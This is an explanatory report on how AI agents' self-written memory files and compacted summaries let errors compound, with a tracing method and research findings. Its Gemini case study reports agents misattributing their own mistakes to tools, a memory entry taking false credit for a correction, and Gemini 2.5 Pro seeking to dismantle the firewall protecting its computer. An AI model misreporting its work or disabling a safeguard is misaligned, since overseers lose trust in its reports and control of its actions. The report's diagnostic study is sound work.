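# Self-written notes and summaries as carriers of compounding errors in AI agents

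## How a long-running agent depends on its own notes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program or sending an e-mail, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action. People now leave agents to work this way for days or weeks on tasks such as software or scientific computing. An agent produces far more text in that time than its model can take in at once, so it continues from notes and summaries that it wrote itself. Some of these are wrong. In later sessions, the agent tends to treat the wrong ones as fact, act on them and write them down again, so one slip can grow into a set of records that are consistent with each other but false.

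### What a model keeps between calls

Each time a program sends a language model a text to continue, the model has only that text and what training fixed in its parameters. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an early scheme for the parts of an agent, therefore calls models stateless and places whatever must last in separate memory modules. Anthropic's developer interface for its model Claude is also stateless by default, and *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request. A trial feature can hold a conversation on Anthropic's servers, but the conversation expires five minutes after the last request. Developers may also write the model's earlier replies themselves, in which case the model continues from words it never produced and has no copy of its own to compare them with.

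Continuity therefore has to come from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, feeds it text and stores its records. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each query repeats the previous one and adds a step, so the prompt keeps growing.

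A long-running agent is limited by its context window, the text a language model can take into account at one time. Engineers measure the window in tokens, fragments of about four characters. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives one million tokens for the company's current models, roughly 750,000 words of English. Instructions, tool descriptions, tool results, images and the model's own reasoning all take up room in the window, and Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers its user. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the output of a run lasting several days cannot fit into any fixed window. Its example is a window of 128,000 tokens, but an agent that keeps working eventually outgrows a window of one million too.

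Models also get worse at using a text as it grows, long before the context window is full, an effect that engineers call context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which accuracy fell by 14 to 85 percent as the text got longer, even though it still contained everything the model needed. Harnesses for long runs therefore often shorten the history early, for some workloads after only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens.

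### One turn of the cycle

In a hypothetical example, an agent runs a small shop. It watches the stock, orders from a single supplier and answers customers by e-mail.

1. *Act.* On Friday 27 February the agent orders coffee.
2. *Observe.* On Tuesday 3 March a tool returns the message that the coffee has arrived. The order and the message are now part of the trajectory, the step-by-step record of the agent's actions and what the environment returned.
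3. *Write a note.* The agent adds a line to its memory file: "The supplier delivers on Tuesdays." A memory file is text that an agent writes and that the harness puts before it again in later sessions. The agent also has a scratchpad, which does the same for work in progress, and there it lists two customers who are waiting for refunds.
4. *Compact.* By Thursday the history has reached the length at which the harness steps in. A model replaces the history with a shorter summary, so that work can go on. This is compaction. The summary mentions the coffee and the refunds and leaves out the date of the order.
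5. *Start afresh.* A new session begins with an empty window, into which the harness loads the instructions, the summary and the agent's files.
6. *Read the note.* The line about Tuesdays is now in view. The order and the arrival message are not.
7. *Act.* On Thursday 12 March coffee runs low. Since the next delivery will come on Tuesday anyway, the agent waits until Monday to order. But this supplier has no Tuesday round. It delivers two working days after each order, so coffee ordered on Thursday would have come on Monday 16 March. The agent's order comes on Wednesday, and in the meantime the shop runs out.

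The tools returned correct data and the harness loaded the files as designed, but the agent wrote one sentence that claimed more than a single delivery could justify. Nine days later, nothing in its context gave it reason to doubt that sentence.

Real harnesses steer agents towards this routine. Anthropic's *Memory tool* reproduces the instruction given to the model with the tool, which is to check the memory directory before doing anything else, record progress along the way, and assume that the context window may be reset at any moment. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each conversation with a file of the agent's notes from earlier sessions. According to Anthropic, it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, so a correction on line 201 is not in view when work starts. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) recommends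 that a progress file record failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them.

Compaction replaces an agent's history with a summary, whereas note-taking leaves the history in place. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a compaction step that keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs and discards redundant tool output, and it warns that a detail's importance may become clear only later. The agent then works from the summary as if it were the trajectory itself, as Chen and colleagues put it. Developers have some control over what is lost. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, they can choose when to compact and can keep the latest exchanges word for word. They can also compact a conversation that already begins with a summary, and after several rounds the earliest events survive only in a summary of summaries.

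The harness determines whether anyone can trace a note back to the events behind it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that stores every event in an append-only log outside the context window. With such a log, a person who suspects the Tuesday note is wrong can find the one delivery it was based on. The compacted history in Codex is harder to inspect because it includes an item that the model can use but that is encrypted to human readers.

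Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, give the cycle a compact notation. They write a trajectory as

τ = (s₀, o₀, a₀, s₁, o₁, a₁, …)

where s is the state of the environment, o what the agent observes and a what it does. The agent has no direct access to s, so in practice the record of a run holds only the observations and actions. The stored memory at step t is Mₜ. Three operations work on it: formation turns new material into candidate entries, evolution merges, corrects or discards entries, and retrieval selects what the model will see. Retrieval and action then follow

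mₜ = R(Mₜ, oₜ, Q) and aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

where Q is the task, R the retrieval step and π the rule by which the agent turns its inputs into an action. With a short memory file, R can simply load the whole text. A large store needs retrieval in the narrower sense: the harness searches a collection of entries and picks those that seem relevant, often by similarity of meaning or wording.

On 12 March, oₜ is the low stock, Q is the job of running the shop, and mₜ contains the line about Tuesdays. The supplier's real schedule is part of s, which does not appear in the formula for the action. The schedule can influence the agent only if the agent observes it, and the agent didn't check because the note seemed to make checking unnecessary. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap by modelling an agent as acting on a belief state, its internal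 picture of an environment that it cannot fully observe.

### How a record can fail

An omission is something true and needed that is missing from the record. In the shop, the record left out the date of the order, which would have let a later session work out that the coffee took two working days. Omissions are common even when the task is almost entirely to keep complete records. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) examined memory files in which agents had logged shared expenses and found that missing transactions were the most frequent error.

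A false entry is an untrue statement in the record. It may have been wrong when the agent wrote it, as the Tuesday line was. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that read a text linking Voltaire with the 18th century and stored him under the 17th. They call this corruption because the agent distorted correct information that was available to it.

Other entries go stale, meaning they are right at first but become false when the world changes. If the supplier really had a Tuesday round and moved it to Thursdays in June, a line written in March would be correct until then and wrong afterwards, even though no one had edited it. The agent may also learn of the change from information that doesn't mention the old fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months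 later that they broke a leg playing basketball, then asks for help planning their commute. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but a competent assistant should stop recommending it. The best model tested handled 55.2 percent of the queries correctly. Newer models have come out since, so the figure is better evidence that the problem is hard than of how often agents fail at it today.

Writing down a new fact does not by itself remove the old one. A store may then hold both "delivers on Tuesdays" and "delivers on Thursdays", which match a question about deliveries roughly equally well. In *StaleBench* (2026), similarity search over pairs of real facts like these returned the outdated version 53 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

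An entry is unsupported if no observation or earlier record backs it, though it may still be true. In one clear case from the expense logs, an agent recorded a payment with the note "sandwich", although the word appeared nowhere in the conversation and no real transaction had that payer and amount. That entry was both unsupported and false. The Tuesday line is less obvious because a delivery did come on a Tuesday. The observation backs "a delivery came on Tuesday 3 March", but not the general statement. The general statement is an inferred rule, which is a lesson, strategy or generalisation that an agent draws from trajectories and stores.

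An entry can be true even if the information the agent had didn't support it, or supported by that information but still false, as with the same line under different assumptions about the supplier.

| Basis for "The supplier delivers on Tuesdays" | What the supplier does | Status of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| One delivery, on a Tuesday | Runs a fixed Tuesday round | Unsupported, true |
| One delivery, on a Tuesday | Delivers two working days after each order | Unsupported, false from the start |
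| The supplier's printed timetable | Runs a fixed Tuesday round | Supported, true |
| The supplier's printed timetable | Ran a Tuesday round until June, Thursdays since | Supported, stale since June |
| A timetable with a misprint | Runs a fixed Thursday round | Supported, false from the start |

Support can also come from another entry, which can make the label misleading. Yang and colleagues train agents with an automatic check on each change to memory, which passes new content as faithful if either the current input or the previous memory backs it. This is a sensible test for invention, but suppose the shop agent now writes "Place coffee orders on Mondays" based on its Tuesday line. The earlier record supports the new entry, but the advice is bad. If this kind of check misses the first unsupported statement, it may also miss the ones that follow from it.

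Some failures that look like missing notes have other causes. *MemTrace* (2026) sorts errors by the stage at which information is lost or goes unused. The record lacks the information if the agent never captured it, or if a later update or deletion removed it. But the information may also be in the store and not be retrieved, or reach the model and not affect the answer. Adding a fact to the notes does not help an agent that already has it and fails to use it.

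### Mistakes without an attacker

An outsider can also plant a false entry through a memory injection attack, which gets an agent to store a false statement so that it will act on it later. Yang and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate line of research, and this report is about the agent's own errors. Lin and colleagues call these errors endogenous, meaning that they arise in the agent's processing, from a misreading, a hasty generalisation or a careless summary, while everyone involved acts in good faith.

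The origin of a false line in the memory file may make little difference to the session that reads it, but it matters a great deal for prevention. An attacker has to get text past some boundary, which a harness can guard by treating outside input as untrusted. The shop agent crossed no such boundary, because it had permission to write to its own memory file and doing so was part of its job.

### Lost detail or unverified notes

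Someone who runs a long-running agent has to weigh two problems with its notes. The first is that summaries and short notes lose detail the agent will need. The operator can address this by having the agent write longer summaries, keep full logs, and delete less. The second is that notes contain statements nobody has checked against the world, some of them false. The operator can address this by having the agent write less or check more before writing. These remedies conflict because an agent that keeps more text also keeps more unchecked statements.

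It is an open question whether omissions or false notes do more harm. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the failures they saw after compaction to omissions, but how often an error occurs doesn't show how much harm it does. An agent that lacks a fact may notice the gap and look it up, which means repeating some work, or it may carry on unaware and break something. A false note may sit unused for months, or it may affect every order the shop places.

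It is hard to say whether the note or the summary caused the shop's empty shelf. The note was faulty because the agent generalised from one delivery. The summary then dropped the order date, the only detail in the record that pointed to the real schedule.

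## How to trace a false belief through an agent's records

The Tuesday note is easy to trace because it rested on one delivery and led to one late order. After months of work, the same kind of mistake may have passed through dozens of summaries, changing its wording and gathering apparent support. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* points out that an agent still in the session where it made a mistake can check its action log. After enough summaries, only the conclusion survives and the next reader takes it as given, so anyone diagnosing the run also has to go back to the log.

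Here, a belief is a statement that an agent writes down and acts on. The method for tracing it is the same whether or not the model believes it in any richer sense.

### The procedure

1. *Find the first record.* Start from the entry that looks wrong and search backwards. Search for the claim and not only for its wording, since an agent may write "bug" in one month and "attack" in another.
2. *Recover what the agent observed at that moment.* Open the tool result or screenshot and describe it without the agent's explanation. "The page did not change after the click" is an observation, while "the button is broken" is already a theory.
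3. *Put the later versions in order.* Wherever the claim grew stronger or broader, check whether a new observation came in between.
4. *List the actions that rested on it.* Include what the agent stopped doing. This gives the cost of the error.
5. *Collect the contrary evidence.* Look for results, messages and people that contradicted the belief, and note how the agent accounted for each.
6. *Establish what ended it, and whether it ended.* Read the memory file again some sessions later, then compare it with what the agent does. An agent can keep a correction on file and carry on as before.

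Some records are better evidence than others. A tool result shows what happened. A memory file shows what later sessions read, so it helps explain why the agent acted but is less reliable as evidence of what happened. An agent's visible reasoning needs particular care because another model may have summarized it. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a second, smaller model summarized the reasoning displayed for two Google models, because its relaxed tone clashed with what the agents wrote in chat and in memory.

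### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hostile adversary

Those two models worked in the AI Village, an experiment by AI Digest, which publishes interactive explainers about AI. Since April 2025, AI Digest has given language-model agents their own computers, a group chat and open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent adds to its memory file at the end of every session. Gemini 2.5 Pro joined on 24 April 2025 and was still working there in November 2026, so its records cover an unusually long period. They are also unusually open, because visitors can read the agents' chat logs, reasoning and memory.

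The site's timeline is less reliable. Claude models write its summaries, which AI Digest warns may contain inaccuracies. According to one summary, Gemini failed to list a single product in a merchandise contest in the summer of 2025. But according to staff notes in AI Village's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, its shop went online 13 days before the contest ended and made four sales.

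That contest is a good place to start the trace. Gemini wrote the T-shirt article itself, and in it blamed a Firefox password-manager bug for blocking a sign-up form on the first day. It also reported a "Publish" button that did not respond and a drawing program that opened on its own. According to the staff notes, the password manager did not cause the sign-up problem, and most of the other "bugs" were Gemini's own misclicks and wrongly filled fields. The software connecting Gemini to its terminal did have a real problem at some point. The false belief may have started earlier, since Gemini spent three days of the previous week in Firefox's source code over an interface bug, according to the model-written timeline.

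Gemini had observed that its clicks did not produce the expected change. Either a broken button or a click in the wrong place would explain that. On 10 July a staff member, Zak, found that Gemini was misusing the function that returns an element's position on the screen, and so was clicking on the wrong things. Repeating a click at the same wrong coordinates produces the same failure, so Gemini learned little from further attempts.

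By then Gemini had already drawn the larger conclusion that it was cut off from all outside help and could not contact the administrators. It wrote this on 9 July in a plea for help on a public website. Carrigan quotes the plea at length in *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*. In fact, Gemini had e-mailed the Village's helpdesk and ignored the reply.

The claim changed several times over the next sixteen months. Kozobarich and Horwitz, outside observers of the Village, quote a passage from Gemini's memory file about a correction in December 2025. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reproduces a message from May 2026, and AI Village's staff post *Saving Gemini* quotes the manifesto that followed. AI Digest's profile page *Gemini 2.5 Pro* shows the opening of the memory file as it stood in November 2026.

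| Date | What Gemini wrote | Where | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | It was stuck because of "a fundamentally broken environment" | Public plea | Misclicks and one real terminal fault |
| Before December 2025 | Named failures, such as the "Atlas of Friction" and the "Systemic Quarantine" | Bug reports | Mainly its own errors, according to the Village's director |
| December 2025 | These were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes" | Memory file | The director's explanation |
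| 25 May 2026 | A "Filesystem Write Revocation attack" | Message to the other agents | Probably an ordinary disk fault |
| June 2026 | "Irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary" | Manifesto | No known event that needed an adversary to explain it |
| 22 June 2026 | It retracted the adversary theory | Message, then memory file | Two successful network tests |
| November 2026 | "A critical GUI failure" had forced it to work from the command line | Memory file | An interface problem of unknown cause |

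The important change is from treating the environment as broken to treating it as hostile. A fault and an attacker can produce the same error message, so the message alone doesn't justify concluding that the environment is hostile. Kozobarich and Horwitz found that Gemini was already writing about "systemic hostility" and "adaptive security barriers" before May 2026, phrases that describe software failures as if someone intended them. The May message then described the attacks as "still in effect", as if their existence had already been established.

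The December entry shows that a correction in the memory file may achieve little. Adam, the Village's director, had told the agents that their problems were mainly user error, and Gemini recorded this as a collapse of its whole framework. But in a later chess tournament, it again asked the helpdesk to deal with "game-breaking bugs". Staff suggested workarounds because it was the last day, and Gemini withdrew from the tournament. Gemini had condemned its old theories in the entry, but the part that Kozobarich and Horwitz quote includes no instruction for the next failed click, such as checking the coordinates first.

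An agent can also record a correction but misstate how it was made. Gemini 3 Pro, another agent in the Village, refused to take Adam's word about some supposed bugs and asked for a human volunteer to reproduce them, but the volunteer could not. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its memory that it had debunked the bugs by rigorous testing, and left Adam out. The entry was right about the bugs, but the agent would learn from it in a later session that its own checks catch such errors, when in this case other people had caught them.

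#### What rested on the belief

In 2025 the belief led Gemini to report bugs instead of doing its work. It once led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they documented 26 supposed bugs. The effects were more serious in 2026. According to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), Gemini spent all of 15–19 June investigating a "hostile environment" inside a text adventure, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and finished no games. It then tried to install Hyphanet, a peer-to-peer network designed to resist censorship, to publish its manifesto, and interpreted its difficulties as a lockdown. By 22 June, still acting on the false belief, it was looking for ways to dismantle the firewall that protected its computer.

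#### How Gemini explained away the evidence

On 22 June the staff asked all the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) preserves some of Gemini's messages from that day. In one, sent just after a web search for firewall tools had worked normally, Gemini reported that its more specific wording had got past the blockade and concluded that the adversary was filtering by keyword. Gemini would have taken a failed search as evidence of filtering too, so no search result could have counted against its theory.

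Gemini treated its firewall program in much the same way. The program listed blocked connections on three ports, the numbered channels computers use to exchange data. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the helpers, explained that these were incoming connections, which a firewall normally blocks. They were not evidence that anything was stopping Gemini from reaching the internet.

#### What ended it

Several agents urged Gemini to run two tests before touching the firewall. The first used curl, a program that requests a web address and prints the response. The second simulated a software installation, which works out the packages a program needs without installing anything. A network blockade should have made the first test fail, and probably the second. Both succeeded, and Gemini withdrew the theory.

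Gemini could have explained these results away too, by supposing that the adversary had let the tests through. The tests may have worked because they targeted the network blockade, a claim specific enough to be disproved, rather than the adversary, who could be behind any result. The other agents had also insisted on looking at the evidence before acting, which made it harder to reinterpret the outcome afterwards. But the record doesn't show whether the tests or the persuasion changed Gemini's mind, since up to fifteen agents were telling it at the same time that nobody was attacking it. According to the staff post, the change of mind took nine minutes, while in the model-written summary the day's events, including the later installation of Hyphanet, took about three hours.

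According to the staff, the correction was in Gemini's memory by the end of the day and still there a week later. They add that Gemini resumed work on the Village's goals but was no better at achieving them, and now blamed bugs instead of the adversary. At the start of the November memory file, Gemini attributes a series of failed code submissions to its own overconfidence. But according to AI Digest's model-written profile, Gemini twice misread a list and announced that all its code repositories had disappeared. The profile also contains a claim that the June retraction did not hold "for long", but no date or example of Gemini returning to the adversary theory. The evidence better supports the conclusion that Gemini dropped the theory, at least for a time, but kept its habit of blaming the tools.

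### Context poisoning in Gemini Plays Pokémon

In 2025 an independent developer had Gemini 2.5 play *Pokémon Blue* in a harness that kept a list of goals and a running summary in the model's context window. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes how the model became fixated on an item that did not exist in the game. In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants a special item called Tea. Gemini spent many hours searching for the Tea.

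The second step of the procedure gives a different answer here than it did in the Village. The guard was real, but nothing Gemini observed in the game mentioned Tea. The item came from what the model had learned in training about other versions of the game. The error was also hard to notice because it took the form of a goal. "Find the Tea" presupposes that the Tea exists without stating it, so an agent checking its notes for false statements could pass over the line. Failing to find the Tea was weak evidence that it didn't exist, since an unfinished search looks much the same whether the item is well hidden or absent.

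The report calls a severe form of such fixations "context poisoning", in which several parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, contain misinformation about the state of the game. This can take a very long time to undo, partly because a model that corrects its summary may still read the old goal and copy the error back into the summary. For a second run, the developer told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This prevented several such inventions, but it may also have kept the model from using helpful knowledge.

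### Signs in the log

Someone watching a run can look for a few patterns without knowing the truth of the matter:

- *Certainty grows while the observations stay the same.* Gemini went from a broken environment to irrefutable proof of an enemy, and what it observed was still failed actions.
- *Every failure has the same cause.* Gemini blamed its environment for trouble with Firefox, Gmail, its files and its network. These systems have little in common except the agent using them, so its own actions should have been an early suspect.
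- *Records cite only earlier records.* Follow each reference back. If the chain ends in another note and never reaches a tool result, the entry is unsupported. Names for failures make such chains easy to build. When Gemini clicked on a chat icon that did not exist and a calculator opened, this became the "chat-to-calculator bug", and from then on an agent could cite the name without returning to the click.

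Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what is wrong with the first and last of these. For a belief H and a new item of evidence e,

P(H | e) / P(¬H | e) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(e | H) / P(e | ¬H)]

The left side is the odds on H after seeing e. The last factor is how likely e would be if H were true, divided by how likely it would be if H were false. Suppose e is a note that the agent wrote because it already believed H. The agent would have written the note whether or not H was true, so the factor is about 1 and the odds should not change. According to the model-written summary of 22 June, Gemini had documented "systemic hostile attacks" 58 times in the previous week. Those reports provide no evidence beyond the failures they describe, and an agent that counts each one as new evidence will become almost certain of its belief whether or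 not it is true.

An operator can use these signs to decide where to look, but they don't settle whether the agent is wrong. Two days after the retraction, Gemini spent most of a session posting identical distress messages about a text-encoding error. The messages looked like its earlier false alarms, but AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) describes Gemini's computer as frozen, and an administrator eventually came to help. In September 2025, according to the model-written timeline, the agents could not reproduce 48 percent of the bugs they had reported. Some of the rest may have been real, although an agent that makes the same mistake as another will also "reproduce" the bug.

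### From a trace to a cause

A trace shows the order of events, but not how often such errors occur, because people publish the striking cases and don't report an agent that blames a button once and then clicks in the right place. It also doesn't show what would have happened without the notes. By August 2026 the main Village had 27 agents, each a different model, and AI Village names Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most notable examples of agents drifting from their goals. This suggests that keeping notes is not enough by itself to make errors compound in this way. But with one run per model, we can't tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro has a weakness or had bad luck early in its run.

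Stronger claims about the case need more evidence than its logs. The same staff post refers to an analysis concluding that despair had pushed Gemini into misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers or users want. In 2026 AI Digest also published a guest post about Gemini 2.5 Pro whose title includes the words "Natural Case Study of Compounding Misalignment". Such claims are hard to establish from a natural case study because no second Gemini worked through the same months with the false entries removed.

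*Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes that comparison on a much smaller scale. Its agents build towers of blocks in a simulated world and learn by writing notes in memory files. Agent 7 built poorly, and a shortage of blocks could not explain this because its file contained a technique for getting blocks out of rock. The file also contained the false belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that the agent should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent's score for its tallest tower rose significantly. Erasing the useful rock technique from another agent's file made that agent build worse, so the benefit did not come simply from shortening the file.

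An operator who keeps old copies of a memory file can test whether a suspect entry changes the agent's results. The operator starts several runs from the current file and several from a copy without the entry, gives them all the same task, and compares the results. The copy must leave out every restatement of the belief, including any in the summary or the list of goals, or the agent may write the entry again.

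## What to let the agent write down

Erasing a false entry can improve an agent's results, but by then the agent may have acted on it for months. An operator can also intervene when the agent writes, by telling it what to record or by having the harness reject some entries. How well this works depends on the kind of statement being recorded.

### Five kinds of entry

Suppose the shop agent adds five lines to its memory file at the end of an afternoon. In a later session, it will read all of them as facts about the shop, though the evidence behind them varies widely.

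| Entry | Kind | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The card payment at 15:10 returned an error" | Observation | The agent miscopies a detail, or leaves out the time so that old news looks current |
| "Sent both refunds" | Claim of completed work | The agent started the work and assumed that it succeeded |
| "The payment provider is blocking us" | Causal explanation | Another cause would produce the same error |
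| "Order coffee filters on Monday" | Plan | The reason for it disappears, or was false to begin with |
| "Always retry failed payments twice" | Inferred rule | It holds only under conditions that the entry leaves out |

Anyone with the log can check an observation. The log is less useful for checking whether work was completed. A refund tool may accept a request that the bank rejects an hour later, so the agent has to look at the account again. Checking an explanation requires a test that separates the possible causes. A plan can depend on a false statement without containing it, as Gemini's search for the Tea did. Rules are the hardest to check because they also cover cases that haven't happened yet. For example, after a few brief network faults, an agent may adopt a rule to retry failed payments, then charge a customer twice when a payment goes through but its confirmation fails.

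### Facts that change on the way into memory

Even plain facts often go wrong when a model writes them down. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested six memory systems, which are programs that pick facts out of a conversation, store them as short entries and update them later. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users, and marked almost 15,000 facts that a system should store. Besides asking questions, they used GPT-4o to compare the stored entries with the marked facts after each session, which can show where an error arose. Most earlier tests only asked questions at the end, which can only reveal that an answer is wrong.

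The researchers also planted false details, which the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and names Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark.

Systems that captured more of the facts also tended to let in more of these details. MemOS stored 74.1 percent of the marked facts correctly but ignored only 44.9 percent of the false details. Memobase ignored 80.8 percent of them and captured just 14.6 percent of the facts. MemOS got its high coverage by storing 71,793 entries, nearly five for every marked fact. When the researchers padded the conversations with irrelevant material to about a million tokens per user, it captured 81.9 percent of the facts and ignored only 28.9 percent of the false details. (Several of the researchers work for the company that makes MemOS.)

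The researchers could inspect the entries of five systems, and none scored above 62 percent for the accuracy of everything it stored. But in the shorter conversations, entries that matched a marked fact scored at least 86 percent, so the low overall scores came mainly from entries that matched no marked fact.

Updates failed in a different way, almost always because the system made no update at all. When a user reported a change, such as a promotion, MemOS updated its memory correctly 62.1 percent of the time and the other systems less than half the time. Wrong updates stayed below 2 percent for every system, but Chen, Niu and colleagues warn against reading this as a strength, since a system that never stored the old fact has nothing to update.

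The conversations were about people's lives, so the rates may not carry over to an agent that mostly reads tool results. But the planted details came from the assistant's own words, which suggests that an agent should copy facts from the tool result and not from its earlier comments on it. Compaction can undo this precaution if the summarizing model adds a statement of its own.

### Records of finished tasks

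Many harnesses store finished tasks and show the agent the most similar ones when a new task comes in. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied three such agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*: one answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks in network traffic. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output often closely resembled the stored output. This helps if the stored output was right, but otherwise it repeats the mistake. When the researchers added noise to the driving agent's initial records, its performance dropped within 500 tasks, even though it added no records of its own.

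The researchers compared three policies for adding records: keep every run, keep runs that pass a coarse check, or keep only runs that pass a strict one. For the health-records agent, the coarse check was the agent's own claim that it had finished the work. For the other two agents, a language model made the coarse judgement. The strict check compared each output with the known correct one.

To see how errors build up, Xiong and colleagues also ran the driving agent with a memory that stored correct paths instead of the agent's own. An agent that kept every run, or every run that passed the coarse check, fell further and further behind this error-free version. An agent that kept only runs that passed the strict check caught up after about 2,000 tasks.

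The researchers then tried deleting records that the harness rarely retrieved, records that led to poor results, or both. The table gives success rates in percent, with the coarse check before the slash and the strict check after it.

| Records deleted | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 / 38.9 | 37.0 / 50.9 | 60.7 / 63.3 |
| Rarely retrieved | 30.3 / 39.0 | 36.4 / 50.9 | 59.6 / 61.8 |
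| Poor results | 32.0 / 42.7 | 34.0 / 51.8 | 53.1 / 67.7 |
| Both | 29.5 / 42.9 | 35.6 / 49.8 | 53.8 / 63.5 |

The strict check did better than the coarse check in every comparison. For health records, it left 1,012 records in memory instead of 1,881, and success was 7.5 points higher. Adding both kinds of deletion cut memory to 248 records and raised success by another four points.

Deletion by results turns later tasks into quality labels for earlier records. Each time the harness retrieves a record, it notes how well the new task went. Once it has retrieved the record often enough (about five times in these experiments), it deletes the record if

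(1/n) Σ Φₘ ≤ β

where n is the number of retrievals, Φₘ the score of the m-th task that used the record, and β a threshold. The labels are free in the sense that the agent performs those tasks anyway. They can also expose a record that was correct but misleads, because a new task looks similar and needs a different answer. A check at the time of writing would miss that.

The labels are only as reliable as the scores they are based on. Deleting records by their results helped all three agents when the strict check was used. With the coarse check, it cut the network agent's success rate from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, because a judge that makes mistakes also deletes good records.

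*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to chains of records. It tracks which memories the agent had retrieved when it created a new one, and passes credit from later results back along the chain. In the shop, a late delivery would count against "Place coffee orders on Mondays" and also against the Tuesday line the agent had retrieved when it wrote that note.

A strict check requires knowing the right answer, which an operator rarely does in a live run, though software tests and bank balances are close substitutes. The agent's own claim of success is usually the easiest signal to collect, but the health-records result shows that relying on it can do harm.

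### Stored rules and error reproduction

Deleting a false rule also may not remove the error behind it, because the agent can relearn the error from actions it took while following the rule. Suppose the shop agent follows its line about Tuesday deliveries and places every coffee order on a Monday. The supplier delivers two working days after each order, so the coffee now comes every Wednesday. After two months, the harness prompts the agent to draw lessons from its trajectories, and it writes, "The supplier delivers on Wednesdays." The new line repeats the mistaken idea of a fixed delivery day, and eight deliveries now appear to support it. The agent could have written it even if the operator had deleted the Tuesday line the day before.

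*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. An agent acts on a mistaken rule in its notes, the action becomes part of a trajectory, and a model that later looks for lessons in that trajectory writes the error down again. This can happen even if every observation is true. The shop's delivery record is accurate, but it includes no orders placed on any other day.

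The researchers compared four memory designs to test whether agents do better without stored rules. Three open-weight models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it) worked on household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and school science experiments in ScienceWorld. In each of ten rounds, the agents attempted 50 training tasks and updated their memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agents on separate tasks. The figures below are averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark after the last round.

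| Memory design | What the agent receives with a new task | Success (%) | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Records of similar past tasks | 53.5 | 9.5 |
| Rules | Stored rules, strategies and summaries | 49.0 | 10.2 |
| Both | Records and stored rules | 49.3 | 9.5 |
| Temporary guidance | Records, or advice drawn from them for this task and then discarded | 59.9 | 9.3 |

A standard agent without memory averaged about 41 percent, so stored rules did help. Trajectories helped more, and adding rules to them lowered success in seven of the nine combinations. With both in memory, Llama got worse in later rounds, most clearly on the science tasks, where it finished at 7.2 percent, compared with 9.4 percent without memory.

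In the design with temporary guidance, the harness can pass on old trajectories as they are. It can also have the model extract from them a pattern of successful actions, a broader strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. If an earlier agent tried to heat a tomato in the microwave without picking it up first, the advice for heating an egg might be to take hold of it before anything else. The harness usually picks the option with the highest value of

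U = r̂ + c √(ln N / n)

where r̂ is the option's average reward on similar past tasks, N the number of such tasks that the harness looks up, n how many of them used the option, and c a constant. The second term gives rarely tried options a chance. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the option took an extra model call.

The 6.4-point lead over stored trajectories may come partly from this selector rather than entirely from discarding the guidance. A cleaner comparison changed only whether the harness stored the guidance afterwards. Discarding it raised Llama's success from 26.7 to 54.7 percent on household tasks and from 34.0 to 46.3 percent on shopping. Qwen gained 3.3 points on household tasks and 6.7 on shopping.

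This is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm in these tests, but not that error reproduction was the reason. An agent would also do worse if it simply reread a bad rule, or if its rules took up space that useful records could have filled.

#### What the provenance audit found

In an appendix, the researchers tested more directly for error reproduction. They traced which stored rules were in view during each trajectory to identify the older rules that were "parents" of a new one. They flagged a rule if performance on test tasks was at least five percentage points worse with it than without it. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama on household tasks.

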